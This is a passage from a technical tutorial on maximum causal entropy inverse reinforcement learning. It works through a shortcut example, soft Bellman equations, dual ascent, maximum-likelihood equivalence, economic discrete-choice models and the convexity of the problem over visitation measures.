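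The approximate formula from 2008 multiplies the exponential of each trajectory's return by its transition probabilities. This gives three weights:

- safe path: e¹ ≈ 2.72
- shortcut that succeeds: ½ · e¹ ≈ 1.36
- shortcut that fails: ½ · e⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0

The probability of taking the shortcut is 1.36/4.08, or one third. Ziebart and colleagues (2008) describe the weight of an action as the expected exponentiated reward of the paths that begin with it.

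With causal entropy, we average over the random outcomes before taking the exponential. The weights are e¹ for the safe path and e⁻⁴⁹·⁵ for the shortcut, so the probability of the shortcut is about e⁻⁵⁰·⁵, or 1.2 × 10⁻²². If we instead maximise the true trajectory entropy over realisable policies, the shortcut also gets the bonus of log 2 for its random outcome, which doubles its weight and raises its probability to about 2.3 × 10⁻²².

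Now suppose both outcomes of the shortcut return 1. The table shows the probability of taking the shortcut in both versions. It also includes trajectory entropy without the restriction to realisable policies, and the exact mixture that Ziebart and colleagues approximated in 2008.

| Model | Outcomes 1 or −100 | Both outcomes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory entropy, any distribution | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Trajectory entropy, realisable policies | 2.3 × 10⁻²² | 2/3 |
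| 2008 model, exact mixture | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 2008 model, approximation | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Causal entropy | 1.2 × 10⁻²² | 1/2 |

When both outcomes return 1, there is no reason to prefer either action. Trajectory entropy still favours the shortcut because two of the three possible trajectories take it. The 2008 approximation does not have this fault, since ½e¹ + ½e¹ = e¹.

It is too optimistic, but only when the outcomes differ in value. The exponential of a very bad return is practically zero, so the size of the loss has almost no effect. If we replace −100 with −1,000, the probability is still one third. In logarithms, the shortcut's value is log(½e¹ + ½e⁻¹⁰⁰) ≈ 1 − log 2, or about 0.31, as if the agent could guarantee success by giving up 0.69 in reward. In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues called this interpretation of their earlier approach "disconcerting".

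The exact mixture has a related fault, which is that the modelled agent acts as if it knew the outcome in advance. The shortcut would succeed on half of all trips. The agent takes it on half of those trips and on almost none of the others, so it takes the shortcut a quarter of the time and almost never fails. A real agent that took the shortcut that often would fail on one trip in eight.

Discounting can make the optimism worse. If the safe path takes one step longer, so that its reward is multiplied by γ, the 2008 approximation favours the shortcut whenever γ is below 1 − log 2, about 0.31. Causal entropy never favours the shortcut, because the expected return of the safe path is always higher.

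### Effects on the inferred reward

These faults also distort the reward we infer from demonstrations. Suppose success has a reward of 0 on either path, a failed shortcut has a reward of −c, where c is unknown, and the only feature counts failures. The demonstrator takes the shortcut on 10% of trips and therefore fails on 5% of trips.

Under causal entropy, the odds of taking the shortcut are e^(−c/2). Setting them equal to the required 0.1/0.9 gives c = 4.39. Trajectory entropy over realisable policies doubles the odds for any given c, so a larger penalty, c = 5.78, is needed to cancel the bonus for noise.

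The 2008 approximation errs in the other direction. With the exact passes of Snoswell and colleagues, it matches the 5% failure rate at c = 1.85, but only by predicting that the demonstrator takes the shortcut on 37% of trips and succeeds on 86% of those. An agent that took the shortcut that often would actually fail on 18% of trips. Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee requires the features to match in the real environment, so it doesn't apply here.

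The published 2008 passes can't fit this demonstrator. They use the true transition probabilities to count visits, but their action probabilities have the same optimism. However large c becomes, the shortcut keeps a probability of at least one third and the predicted failure rate stays above one sixth, so the search would keep raising the penalty forever.

In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues compared MCE IRL with a model of the 2008 type in a simulated game of pursuit. Three agents moved around a four-by-four grid. Each had its own probability (between 0.2 and 1) that an attempted move would succeed, and each liked or disliked sharing a square with particular others. For each of six settings, the researchers trained both methods on five trajectories of 40 steps and tested them on one. MCE IRL consistently predicted the agents' actions better. The simulated agents followed optimal policies for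 randomly chosen planning horizons, not maximum-causal-entropy policies, so the data were not generated by the model that MCE IRL assumes. The test was small, however, and both methods had to learn the rewards of several interacting agents at once.

### The worst-case guarantee

The main theoretical argument for causal entropy is a theorem in the 2010 paper that extends a result by Grünwald and Dawid to sequential prediction. It uses the forecasting game from the background section, but the forecaster now watches a demonstrator. At each step the forecaster sees the states and actions so far and assigns a probability to each possible next action, and the losses add up along the trajectory. The forecaster is given the transition probabilities and, about the demonstrator, only the feature expectations. The theorem is that the policy with maximum causal entropy is the forecast with the smallest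 worst-case expected loss.

The proof has two steps. Let π be the policy with maximum causal entropy. It has the form log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where Q is the immediate reward θ·φ(s,a) plus the expected V of the next state. When we add up the losses along a trajectory, the V terms after the first cancel on average, leaving

expected loss = E[V(s₀)] − θ·μ̂

where μ̂ is the demonstrator's feature expectations. This is the same for every demonstrator with those feature expectations, so the opponent in this game gains nothing by choosing a difficult one. When the demonstrator follows π itself, the expected loss is the causal entropy of π, so this is the value for all of them.

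The other step is to show that no forecast can do better than π. If the demonstrator follows π and the forecaster announces a different policy, the expected loss is the causal entropy of π plus a KL divergence. The divergence is never negative, so the forecast's loss against this demonstrator, and therefore its worst-case loss, is at least the causal entropy of π.

The shortcut with two equally good outcomes shows why other entropies lack this guarantee. Both actions have the same features, so the forecaster cannot tell which one the demonstrator prefers. An even forecast always has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. The trajectory-entropy forecast gives the shortcut a probability of two thirds, so its loss is log 3, about 1.10, if the demonstrator always takes the safe path.

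That forecast would be the best one if the forecaster also had to predict how the shortcut turns out. The shortcut would then add an unavoidable log 2 to the loss, which the forecaster could offset by giving it a higher probability. With two thirds on the shortcut, the expected loss is log 3 whichever action the demonstrator takes. But understanding a demonstrator doesn't require predicting coin tosses whose odds are already known.

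### What the theorem assumes

The V terms cancel only if the forecaster has the right transition probabilities. The demonstrator in the earlier example takes the shortcut on 10% of trips and fails on 5% of all trips. A forecaster who wrongly believed that the shortcut fails 10% of the time would have to predict that the demonstrator takes it on 50% of trips to explain the same failure rate.

The feature expectations must be right as well, and averages over recorded trips are affected by chance. If ten of 100 recorded trips take the shortcut and seven of those fail instead of the expected five, matching the 7% failure rate implies a 14% chance of taking the shortcut and lowers the inferred penalty from 4.39 to 3.63. If the only recorded trip ends in failure, the average is 1, which no policy can match because none can fail more than half the time.

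A better estimate uses the recorded choices and the known transition probabilities. Ten shortcuts, each with an even chance of failure, count as five expected failures. Ziebart and colleagues noted in 2008 that removing this kind of variance makes better use of limited data. In 2010 they added that the constraints can be met if we calculate both sides with the same model of the environment. Their proof also assumes that the policy gives every action a nonzero probability. A demonstrator who never takes the shortcut breaks this assumption, since only an infinite penalty would reduce the shortcut's probability to zero. Requiring the features to match only within a small tolerance solves the problem.

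Even when all these conditions hold, the theorem is about the forecaster and doesn't imply that the demonstrator plans by maximising reward plus entropy. One demonstrator might take the shortcut on 10% of trips because of a mild dislike of failure. Another might dread failure but misread the road sign one time in ten. A third might be in a hurry on one day in ten. For all three, the 10% forecast is right and the fitted penalty is 4.39, although their attitudes to failure differ greatly.

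Researchers who use the method tend to be careful about how they interpret θ. Ziebart and colleagues wrote in 2010 that one should interpret the utilities in their model as "potentials" for inferring a distribution over decisions. Gleave and Toyer consider it only "(somewhat) justified" to read θ as reward weights, and their justification is that the equations for Q and V resemble those of ordinary planning. The claim that θ is what the demonstrator wants needs separate evidence about how the demonstrator makes decisions.

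### Deterministic environments

The 2008 and 2010 models are identical when every action has a single possible result, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes. The transition entropy is then zero, and averaging over one outcome gives the same answer before or after taking the exponential. Gleave and Toyer's proof also requires a fixed starting state. If the start is random, using a single partition function for all trajectories overstates the probability of good starting states. The 2008 study of taxi drivers avoided this problem because it took the origin of each trip as given.

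The 2008 approximation can be poor even in a nearly deterministic environment. Suppose an action has a 99% chance of returning 0 and a 1% chance of returning −100. Its expected return is −1, so under maximum causal entropy it is 0.37 times as likely as a safe action that returns 0. Under the 2008 approximation it is 0.99 times as likely, so the possible loss has almost no effect. The approximation is reasonable only if the random outcomes have similar values, even when the unusual ones are rare.

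The deterministic case is still a common way to teach the subject. Gammelli and colleagues do not mention causal entropy in the part of their textbook on maximum entropy, even for stochastic environments. By contrast, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) has separate subsections on maximum entropy and maximum causal entropy. The deterministic formula is also easier to approximate from samples, and even Gleave and Toyer assume deterministic transitions when they explain methods that learn without a model of the environment.

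## Deriving the soft Bellman equations and fitting the reward

Lagrange multipliers solve the MCE IRL problem much as they solved Jaynes's problem, with one weight per feature. The derivation is harder here because each choice affects which choices come later. The resulting equations look like those of ordinary planning, with a log-sum-exp in place of the maximum over actions.

### The constrained problem

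Suppose that trajectories have at most T steps, numbered from 0 to T−1. An agent with one step left may have reason to act differently from one with fifty, so the policy πₜ(a|s) can depend on the step. Let μ̂ be the demonstrator's feature expectations. In the version that Gleave and Toyer present, the problem is to maximise

H(π) = E[−Σₜ γᵗ log πₜ(aₜ|sₜ)]

subject to μ(π) = μ̂, and Σₐ πₜ(a|s) = 1 for every state and step

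The transition probabilities are constants here, so the solution can't shift them in the agent's favour. Now let θ put a price on any mismatch in the features. The Lagrangian is

Λ(π,θ) = H(π) + θ·(μ(π) − μ̂)

= E[Σₜ γᵗ (θ·φ(sₜ,aₜ) − log πₜ(aₜ|sₜ))] − θ·μ̂

The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so for a fixed θ the best policy maximises the expected discounted sum of θ·φ(s,a) plus the entropy of its choices. This is a planning problem with θ·φ(s,a) as the reward, so θ, which we introduced to enforce a constraint, acts as a vector of reward weights.

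### Setting the derivative to zero

A small change in πₜ(a|s) matters only if the agent is in state s at step t. Let wₜ(s) = γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s) be the discounted probability of that, and let λₜ(s) be the multiplier that makes the action probabilities sum to 1. The derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to πₜ(a|s) is zero when

wₜ(s) · (Qₜ(s,a) − log πₜ(a|s) − 1) + λₜ(s) = 0

Here Qₜ(s,a) is the immediate reward plus everything the agent expects to collect afterwards, including entropy:

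Qₜ(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a) + E[Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ (θ·φ(sₖ,aₖ) − log πₖ(aₖ|sₖ))], summed over the later steps k

If we divide by wₜ(s) and collect the terms that are the same for every action into Vₜ(s) = 1 − λₜ(s)/wₜ(s), we get

πₜ(a|s) = exp(Qₜ(s,a) − Vₜ(s))

We have not yet fixed λₜ(s), and so Vₜ(s) is still free. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, it has to be

Vₜ(s) = log Σₐ exp(Qₜ(s,a))

The long sum inside Q also simplifies. At the next step, the agent collects Q − log π from whatever action it takes. But log π equals Q − V, so this quantity is V for every action. Everything after the current step therefore reduces to the V of the next state:

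Qₜ(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) Vₜ₊₁(s′), with V = 0 once the trajectory has ended

The formulas for V and Q are the soft Bellman equations. In the ordinary Bellman equations, V is the largest Q instead of the log-sum-exp of Q. We solve the soft equations by starting at the last step and working backwards, which is called soft value iteration. With an infinite horizon, we drop the subscript t and solve both equations together. They have exactly one solution if γ is below 1.

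When every action has a single possible result, these equations reduce to the 2008 backward pass, with V = log Z.

A zero derivative doesn't guarantee a maximum. Gleave and Toyer note that the problem is not convex in general, because later action probabilities multiply earlier ones in the feature expectations. Ziebart and colleagues call the same problem convex, but their variables are the products of action probabilities along a whole history. (The problem is also convex in the visitation measure ρ.) For a fixed θ we can check the maximum directly with the log-sum-exp identity from the background section. At the last step it gives

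Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a) + H(π(·|s)) = V(s) − KL(π‖exp(Q − V))

The left side is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only for π = exp(Q − V). Once the policy at the last step is fixed, the same argument applies to each earlier step in turn, back to the first. The only exceptions are states that no policy can reach at a given step, where wₜ(s) is zero and the policy makes no difference, so using the formula is a convention.

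### An example with two states

Suppose there is a single feature and no discounting, and an agent starts in s₀. Action a has feature value 1 and ends the trajectory. Action b has feature value 0 and leads to s₁ with probability one half; otherwise the trajectory ends. At s₁, action c has feature value 2, action d has feature value 0, and both end the trajectory.

With θ = 1, the backward pass gives

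V(s₁) = log(e² + e⁰) = 2.127

Q(s₀,a) = 1 and Q(s₀,b) = 0 + ½ · 2.127 = 1.063

V(s₀) = log(e¹ + e^1.063) = 1.725

The probability of a is exp(1 − 1.725) = 0.484, and the probability of c at s₁ is exp(2 − 2.127) = 0.881. The expected feature is 0.484 × 1 + 0.516 × ½ × 0.881 × 2, or about 0.94.

An ordinary planner would be indifferent at s₀, because a is worth 1 and b is worth half of 2. The soft agent sometimes takes d, which lowers the expected feature after b to 0.881. But the choice at s₁ has an entropy of 0.365 nats, and the agent makes that choice half the time after taking b. The entropy therefore adds 0.183 to the value of b, bringing it to 1.063, slightly more than the value of a.

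The effect of later choices is clearest at θ = 0, when all rewards are zero. V(s₁) is then log 2, so Q(s₀,b) is 0.347 and the agent chooses b with probability 0.586. It favours b because b may lead to a further choice, which would add entropy. The θ = 0 policy has a causal entropy of 0.881 nats, compared with 0.866 for a policy that chooses uniformly in each state.

This affects the inferred reward. Suppose the demonstrator chooses actions by tossing a fair coin in each state. The demonstrator's average feature value is then 0.75, while the θ = 0 policy gives only 0.707. Matching the demonstrator requires a θ of about 0.13, so the fitted reward slightly favours the feature even though the demonstrator has no preference.

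*Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes a remedy, which is to give the entropy in each state its own weight m(s). The value of a state becomes

V(s) = m(s) · log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/m(s))

If we set m(s₁) to 0.1 in the example and leave m(s₀) at 1, the probability of b at θ = 0 falls from 0.586 to 0.509. The researchers fit these weights together with the reward, using features such as how much a road overlaps with others. Their model recovered rewards and trajectories better than the standard one on taxi data and in a grid world, but it also has more parameters, which may explain part of the improvement. It still has a worst-case guarantee, but for a loss that weights errors by m(s).

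### Fitting the weights

So far θ has been fixed. To choose it, substitute the best policy for each θ back into the Lagrangian. Since V₀ is the most reward and entropy that the agent can expect from the start, this gives the dual function

g(θ) = E[V₀(s₀)] − θ·μ̂

g(θ) is an upper bound on the causal entropy of every matching policy, analogous to the bound for whole trajectories. At the minimum of g, a matching policy of the form exp(Q − V) attains this bound.

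The gradient of g is the gap in feature expectations:

∇g(θ) = μ(π_θ) − μ̂

where π_θ is the best policy for θ. In principle θ also affects g by changing the policy, but the policy is already the best one for θ, so a small change in it has no first-order effect. The soft Bellman equations lead to the same answer. The derivative of V is the average of the derivatives of Q, weighted by the action probabilities, and following this rule from step to step adds up the features that the policy expects to meet.

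The dual is again convex, because it is the maximum of functions that are linear in θ. Each step is

θ ← θ + η (μ̂ − μ(π_θ)), with step size η

Gleave and Toyer call this dual ascent, a name that comes from problems stated as minimisation; here g goes down.

Every update needs a backward pass for the policy and a forward pass for its features. Ziebart and colleagues compute the probability Dₜ(s,a) of being in s and taking a at step t by

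Dₜ₊₁(s′,a′) = Σₛ,ₐ Dₜ(s,a) P(s′|s,a) πₜ₊₁(a′|s′)

The algorithm then multiplies the visitation frequencies by the features and sums the results. Using the true transition probabilities is correct in this pass, though it was not in the 2008 algorithm, because the model is now a policy acting in the real environment.

Suppose the demonstrator in the example has an average feature of 0.96. The table shows the model at four values of θ.

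| θ | Probability of a | Probability of c at s₁ | Expected feature | g(θ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.414 | 0.500 | 0.707 | 0.881 |
| 1 | 0.484 | 0.881 | 0.939 | 0.765 |
| 1.23 | 0.490 | 0.921 | 0.960 | 0.763 |
| 2 | 0.498 | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.778 |

At θ = 1 the model falls short by 0.021, so the next step raises θ. The search ends at about θ = 1.23, where g reaches its minimum of 0.763 nats, which is the causal entropy of the fitted policy.

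If we raise the target from 0.96 to 0.97, the maximum attainable entropy falls by 0.013 nats, which is roughly θ times the change. The multiplier θ is therefore the rate at which the maximum entropy falls as the target rises. The same change raises θ from 1.23 to 1.38. The expected feature is close to its limit of 1 and barely responds to θ, so a small error in the demonstrator's average causes a large error in the weight θ.

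### The equivalence with maximum likelihood

MCE IRL has a second derivation as maximum likelihood, just as MaxEnt IRL does. Assume that the demonstrator follows π_θ, and look for the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable. The starting and transition probabilities don't depend on θ, so we can leave them out. Without discounting, substituting Q − V for log π gives

L(θ) = E_demo[Σₜ (θ·φ(sₜ,aₜ) + Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − Vₜ(sₜ))]

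= θ·μ̂ − E[V₀(s₀)] = −g(θ)

The V terms after the first cancel, as in the proof of the worst-case guarantee, so maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising the dual. In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) proved the corresponding result for discounted infinite-horizon problems. Their theorem states that the maximum of L equals the highest causal entropy, but by their definitions it equals minus that entropy. In the example, the maximum of L is −0.763.

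The first line of the derivation uses V at the state that actually came next, whereas Q contains the average of V over all the states that could have come next. Gleave and Toyer note that replacing one with the other is valid for the demonstrator's true distribution but only approximate for a finite sample.

The difference can be serious. Suppose we record 100 trajectories in the example, of which 49 take a and 51 take b. By luck, b leads to s₁ 30 times, and the demonstrator then takes c 28 times and d twice. The average feature is (49 + 56)/100 = 1.05, which no policy can match, so trying to match it would raise θ forever. But the likelihood of the recorded actions, computed with the true transition probabilities, is highest at θ ≈ 1.32. The lucky transitions do not push this estimate to infinity because the likelihood includes only the probabilities of the recorded choices.

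### Discounted likelihood

With γ below 1, Q contains γ times the next V. The V terms then cancel only if the log-probability of the action at step t has a weight of γᵗ. Gleave and Toyer therefore define a "discounted likelihood":

p₀(s₀) · Πₜ P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) · πₜ(aₜ|sₜ)^(γᵗ)

Raising a probability to a power between 0 and 1 increases it, so the results sum to more than 1. With γ = 0.9 and θ = 1, the probabilities at s₁ change from 0.881 and 0.119 to 0.892 and 0.147, a total of 1.04. The discounted likelihood is therefore a criterion for fitting θ, not a probability. It also gives early decisions more influence, and at this γ a decision at step 20 has about 12% of the weight of the first.

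One can instead keep the discounted policy and maximise the ordinary likelihood, in which all decisions count equally. If the demonstrator follows π_θ for some θ, both criteria recover that θ given enough data, provided the data can identify it. If the demonstrator follows no such policy, the two criteria generally give different answers, and only maximising the discounted likelihood matches the discounted features. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the discounted feature gap as the gradient of an unweighted likelihood, but this is generally exact only without discounting.

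### Learning to hover from imperfect demonstrations

Ziebart and colleagues tested the fitted reward on a simulated helicopter with random disturbances. The states and actions are continuous, so the log-sum-exp becomes the logarithm of an integral, which is usually intractable. But in their simulator the next state was a linear function of the current state and action plus Gaussian noise, and the cost was quadratic. Every V is therefore quadratic, and the backward pass has a closed form.

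The features are products of pairs of state variables. If two controllers have the same averages for all of these products, they have the same expected cost under every quadratic cost function of the state.

The researchers produced five imperfect demonstrations of 100 steps each by adding noise to the actions of an optimal hovering controller. They fitted one cost function with MCE IRL and another with maximum margin planning, the margin-based method from the Pittsburgh comparison. They then computed the optimal controller for each fitted cost and measured its performance under the true cost.

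The maximum-margin controller performed poorly. Ziebart and colleagues attribute this to noise in the demonstrations, since no cost function has an optimal trajectory that matches the demonstrated features. The MCE IRL controller performed at least as well as the demonstrations and often better.

This follows from the form of the fitted policy, which in a linear system with quadratic costs is the optimal action for the fitted cost plus Gaussian noise. The noisy policy matches the demonstrator's features, so it has the same expected cost as the demonstrator. Removing the noise leaves the average path unchanged and reduces the variation around it, which can only lower a quadratic cost that penalises deviations.

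That argument depends on the linear-quadratic setting. In other problems, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers the stochastic policy that matches the features, but not the optimal policy for the fitted weights. That optimal policy may do worse than the demonstrator under the true reward. The test also favoured MCE IRL because its demonstrator, an optimal controller with added noise, was very close to the one the method assumes.

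### The same equations in economics

Economists had arrived at the soft Bellman equations in the 1980s from a different starting point, as Rawat and Rust describe. Rust's model of dynamic discrete choice (1987) works like recursive logit but applies to any decision process. Its random disturbances are payoffs that the agent can see and the researcher can't, so the agent plans optimally and never randomises. If the disturbances are independent Gumbel draws with mean zero and unit scale, Q, V and the choice probabilities are the same as in MCE IRL.

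In this model the entropy term is the average benefit of being able to respond to hidden payoffs. When the agent chooses an action, that action's hidden payoff averages −log π(a|s). In the example at θ = 1, the agent takes d only 12% of the time, when d's hidden payoff is high enough relative to c's, and the average hidden payoff on those occasions is 2.13. For c the average is only 0.13. Weighted by how often each action is chosen, the overall average is 0.365, which is the entropy of the choice at s₁.

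The two accounts predict the same behaviour, so we can't tell from the recorded actions alone whether the demonstrator chooses at random or responds to something we can't see.

### Avoiding the repeated planning

Rust's nested fixed point algorithm has the same structure as MCE IRL. An outer loop changes θ to raise the likelihood, and an inner loop solves the soft Bellman equations for each new θ. If any state can follow any other, the number of operations in one backward step is proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Repeating the whole backward pass for every θ becomes slow in large problems.

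Hotz and Miller's 1993 estimator avoids the inner loop. As Rawat and Rust explain, it first estimates the action probabilities from the data. With those probabilities and the known transitions, we can compute the features and entropy that follow each action, and we need to do so only once. Q is then linear in θ, so we can fit θ with an ordinary logit regression.

In the sample of 100 trajectories, the estimated probability of c is 28/30. This gives an expected feature of 0.933 and an expected entropy of 0.122 after b, so the value of b is 0.933θ + 0.122, while the value of a is θ. Fitting the recorded choices at both states gives a θ of about 1.32, which matches full maximum likelihood to two decimal places without solving the soft Bellman equations. In general, though, the estimator is less precise than full maximum likelihood because errors in the estimated action probabilities affect θ,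 especially when some states have few recorded visits. Aguirregabiria and Mira's 2002 method reduces this imprecision by updating the action probabilities with the fitted model and repeating the regression.

Zeng and colleagues improve the policy by only one step before each update of θ, rather than running the inner loop to completion. Each update uses one trajectory from the demonstrator and one from the current policy. The policy has to adapt faster than the reward so that it stays close to the best policy for the current θ. They proved that the number of steps needed to bring the gradient within a tolerance ε grows in proportion to 1/ε². In simulated robotics tasks, their method did better than the other inverse reinforcement learning and imitation methods they tried.

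### Nonlinear rewards

Feature matching only makes sense for a reward that is linear in θ, but the likelihood is well defined for any reward r_θ(s,a), including a neural network. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) names this as the difference between the two formulations, which are otherwise equivalent over long trajectories. The soft Bellman equations stay the same, with r_θ in place of θ·φ, and the gradient becomes

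∇L(θ) = E_demo[Σₜ γᵗ ∇r_θ(sₜ,aₜ)] − E_π[Σₜ γᵗ ∇r_θ(sₜ,aₜ)], where π is the best policy for r_θ

When the search ends, the policy matches the demonstrator on the derivatives of the reward with respect to θ. These derivatives can themselves depend on θ, so the features being matched are no longer fixed in advance. Gleave and Toyer acknowledge that the maximum-entropy justification no longer applies, but say the method still appears to work well in practice. The worst-case prediction theorem and Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee also depend on matching fixed features.

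The likelihood may also have several maxima, or points where the gradient is zero although the policy doesn't match the demonstrator. If we replace the reward θφ in the two-state example with θ²φ, the gradient becomes 2θ times the feature gap. A gradient search that starts at θ = 0 therefore never moves, even though the policy collects 0.707 of the feature and the demonstrator 0.96. The likelihood has two maxima, at about 1.11 and −1.11, which give the same reward.

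For nonlinear rewards, Zeng and colleagues guarantee only that their algorithm approaches a point with zero gradient. With a linear reward, any such point is a global maximum. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) studies global optimality for reward models with very many parameters.

Part of the original justification still holds if the network computes the reward as a weighted sum of its last hidden layer's outputs, as is common. When the gradient with respect to those final weights is zero, the policy matches the demonstrator on the outputs and has the highest causal entropy of all policies that do. The performance guarantee then covers every true reward that is a weighted sum of the learned outputs. But the network learns the outputs and the weights together from the same demonstrations, and nothing ensures that the outputs include what the demonstrator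 cares about.

Kernel methods avoid the problem by using a very long, possibly infinite, list of features fixed in advance. The reward can then be a complicated function of states and actions while remaining linear in the features. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025) uses this approach for large populations of interacting agents, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* extends it to rewards averaged over time. Both keep the feature-matching constraints and use the Lagrangian to turn the constrained problem into planning with an entropy bonus.

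## The same problem written over visitation measures

The last section applied a method for convex problems to MCE IRL, which is not convex in the policy. The method works because the problem is convex in the visitation measure ρ. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) calls this property of decision processes "hidden convexity".

### A product becomes a sum

In the two-state example, action a earns 1 at once, while action b leads half of the time to s₁, where c earns 2 and d earns nothing. The expected feature is therefore π(a) + π(b)π(c), which contains a product of unknowns. Suppose the demonstrator's average is 0.96. Since π(a) = 1 − π(b) and π(c) = 1 − π(d), matching it requires

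π(b)π(d) = 0.04

An agent can satisfy this by always taking b and then taking d 4% of the time, or by taking b 4% of the time and then always taking d. But averaging the action probabilities of these two policies gives b and d 52% each, and the expected feature drops to 0.73. A convex set contains the average of any two of its members, so the set of matching policies is not convex.

In terms of ρ, the expected feature is ρ(s₀,a) + 2ρ(s₁,c). This is linear, so the average of two matching measures also matches.

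| Behaviour | ρ(s₀,a) | ρ(s₀,b) | ρ(s₁,c) | ρ(s₁,d) | Expected feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always b, then d 4% of the time | 0 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| b 4% of the time, then always d | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Average of the two measures | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

An agent with the averaged measure takes d on 0.02/0.26 = 7.7% of its visits to s₁, instead of 52%. The agent that always takes b reaches s₁ 25 times as often as the other agent, so its action probabilities there get 25 times the weight in the average.

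### The flow constraints

Written out, the flow constraints from the background section are

Σₐ ρ(s,a) = p₀(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s|s′,a′) ρ(s′,a′) for every state s, with ρ(s,a) ≥ 0

Each state gives one linear equation. Adding these equations shows that the entries of ρ total 1/(1−γ), so the feasible set is bounded. It is a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon.

The example has no discounting, but every trajectory ends within two steps, so the totals are still finite. Its flow constraints are

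ρ(s₀,a) + ρ(s₀,b) = 1

ρ(s₁,c) + ρ(s₁,d) = ½ρ(s₀,b)

We can choose any ρ(s₀,b) between 0 and 1, and then any ρ(s₁,d) between 0 and half of ρ(s₀,b). The feasible set is a triangle whose corners are "always a", "b then c" and "b then d". The set of policies is a square, with π(b) along one side and π(d) along the other. All policies with π(b) = 0 correspond to the "always a" corner of the triangle, because they never reach s₁ and so π(d) doesn't affect their visitation measure.

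### One policy for each measure

Every ρ that satisfies the flow constraints is the visitation measure of a policy, which we can find by division:

π(a|s) = ρ(s,a) / Σ_b ρ(s,b)

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, gave a short proof and noted that an equivalent result was already in a 2002 handbook. For a fixed policy π, consider the equations

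ρ(s,a) = π(a|s) · [p₀(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s|s′,a′) ρ(s′,a′)]

The visitation measure of π satisfies them, because each visit to s is either a start or an arrival, and the agent then takes a with probability π(a|s). It is the only solution. The difference δ between any two solutions satisfies the same equations without p₀. Passing δ through the transitions and the policy can't increase its total size Σ|δ|, and the factor γ shrinks it, so Σ|δ| ≤ γ Σ|δ|. Since γ is below 1, δ must be zero.

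If ρ satisfies the flow constraints and we define π by the division above, the bracket equals Σ_b ρ(s,b). Then ρ satisfies the equations for this π, so it must be the visitation measure of π. Conversely, if ρ is the visitation measure of some policy π, then by the equations ρ(s,a) equals π(a|s) times the visits to s, so the division recovers π.

The division fails in a state with no visits. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assign equal probabilities to all actions there and acknowledge that this choice is arbitrary. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* limits the correspondence to states that are reachable from the start, but that isn't quite enough, because an agent that always takes action a never visits s₁, which is reachable. The exception causes little trouble in MCE IRL, because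 with finite weights θ every action has a positive probability and the agent visits every reachable state. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that in continuous spaces the policy is again the conditional distribution of actions given states under ρ.

Mixtures of policies, like the one that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm returns, are therefore never necessary. Syed and colleagues average the visitation measures of the component policies, then divide each state-action value by the total for its state. This gives a single policy with the same expected return as the mixture under every reward, without first drawing a policy at random.

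They also used the flow constraints to turn imitation into a linear programme, which maximises a linear function subject to linear constraints. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted average of known rewards, and looked for the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement over the demonstrator. On a 48×48 grid with 2,304 known rewards, the linear programme took 11 seconds, while the fastest version of an earlier algorithm, which plans repeatedly for changing weights, took 19 minutes.

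But the linear programme did worse than the earlier algorithm in a driving simulator where the demonstrators were not optimal for the true reward. With a fast but careless demonstrator and randomly drawn true weights, it earned 8.84 on average, compared with 9.83 for the earlier algorithm and 8.25 for the demonstrator. Syed and colleagues suggest that the linear programme does not choose well among tied policies. Adding entropy to the objective breaks ties in a definite way, though not necessarily in favour of the policy with the highest return.

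### Causal entropy in terms of ρ

We can add up causal entropy by state-action pair, just as we did for the return:

H(ρ) = −Σₛ,ₐ ρ(s,a) log(ρ(s,a)/d(s)), where d(s) = Σₐ ρ(s,a)

With discounting, this is 1/(1−γ) times the conditional entropy of the action given the state, with both drawn from the normalised ρ. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes planning with an entropy bonus as a linear programme with a conditional-entropy term.

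Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proved that H is strictly concave on the feasible set. Their proof uses the log-sum inequality, which follows from the convexity of x log x. For positive numbers,

x₁ log(x₁/y₁) + x₂ log(x₂/y₂) ≥ (x₁+x₂) log((x₁+x₂)/(y₁+y₂))

with equality only if x₁/y₁ = x₂/y₂. Take two feasible measures, ρ with state marginal d and ρ′ with state marginal d′, and a weight λ between 0 and 1. For each pair (s,a), set

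x₁ = λρ(s,a), y₁ = λd(s), x₂ = (1−λ)ρ′(s,a), y₂ = (1−λ)d′(s)

The weights cancel inside the logarithms on the left. If we sum over all pairs and reverse the signs, we get

H(λρ + (1−λ)ρ′) ≥ λH(ρ) + (1−λ)H(ρ′)

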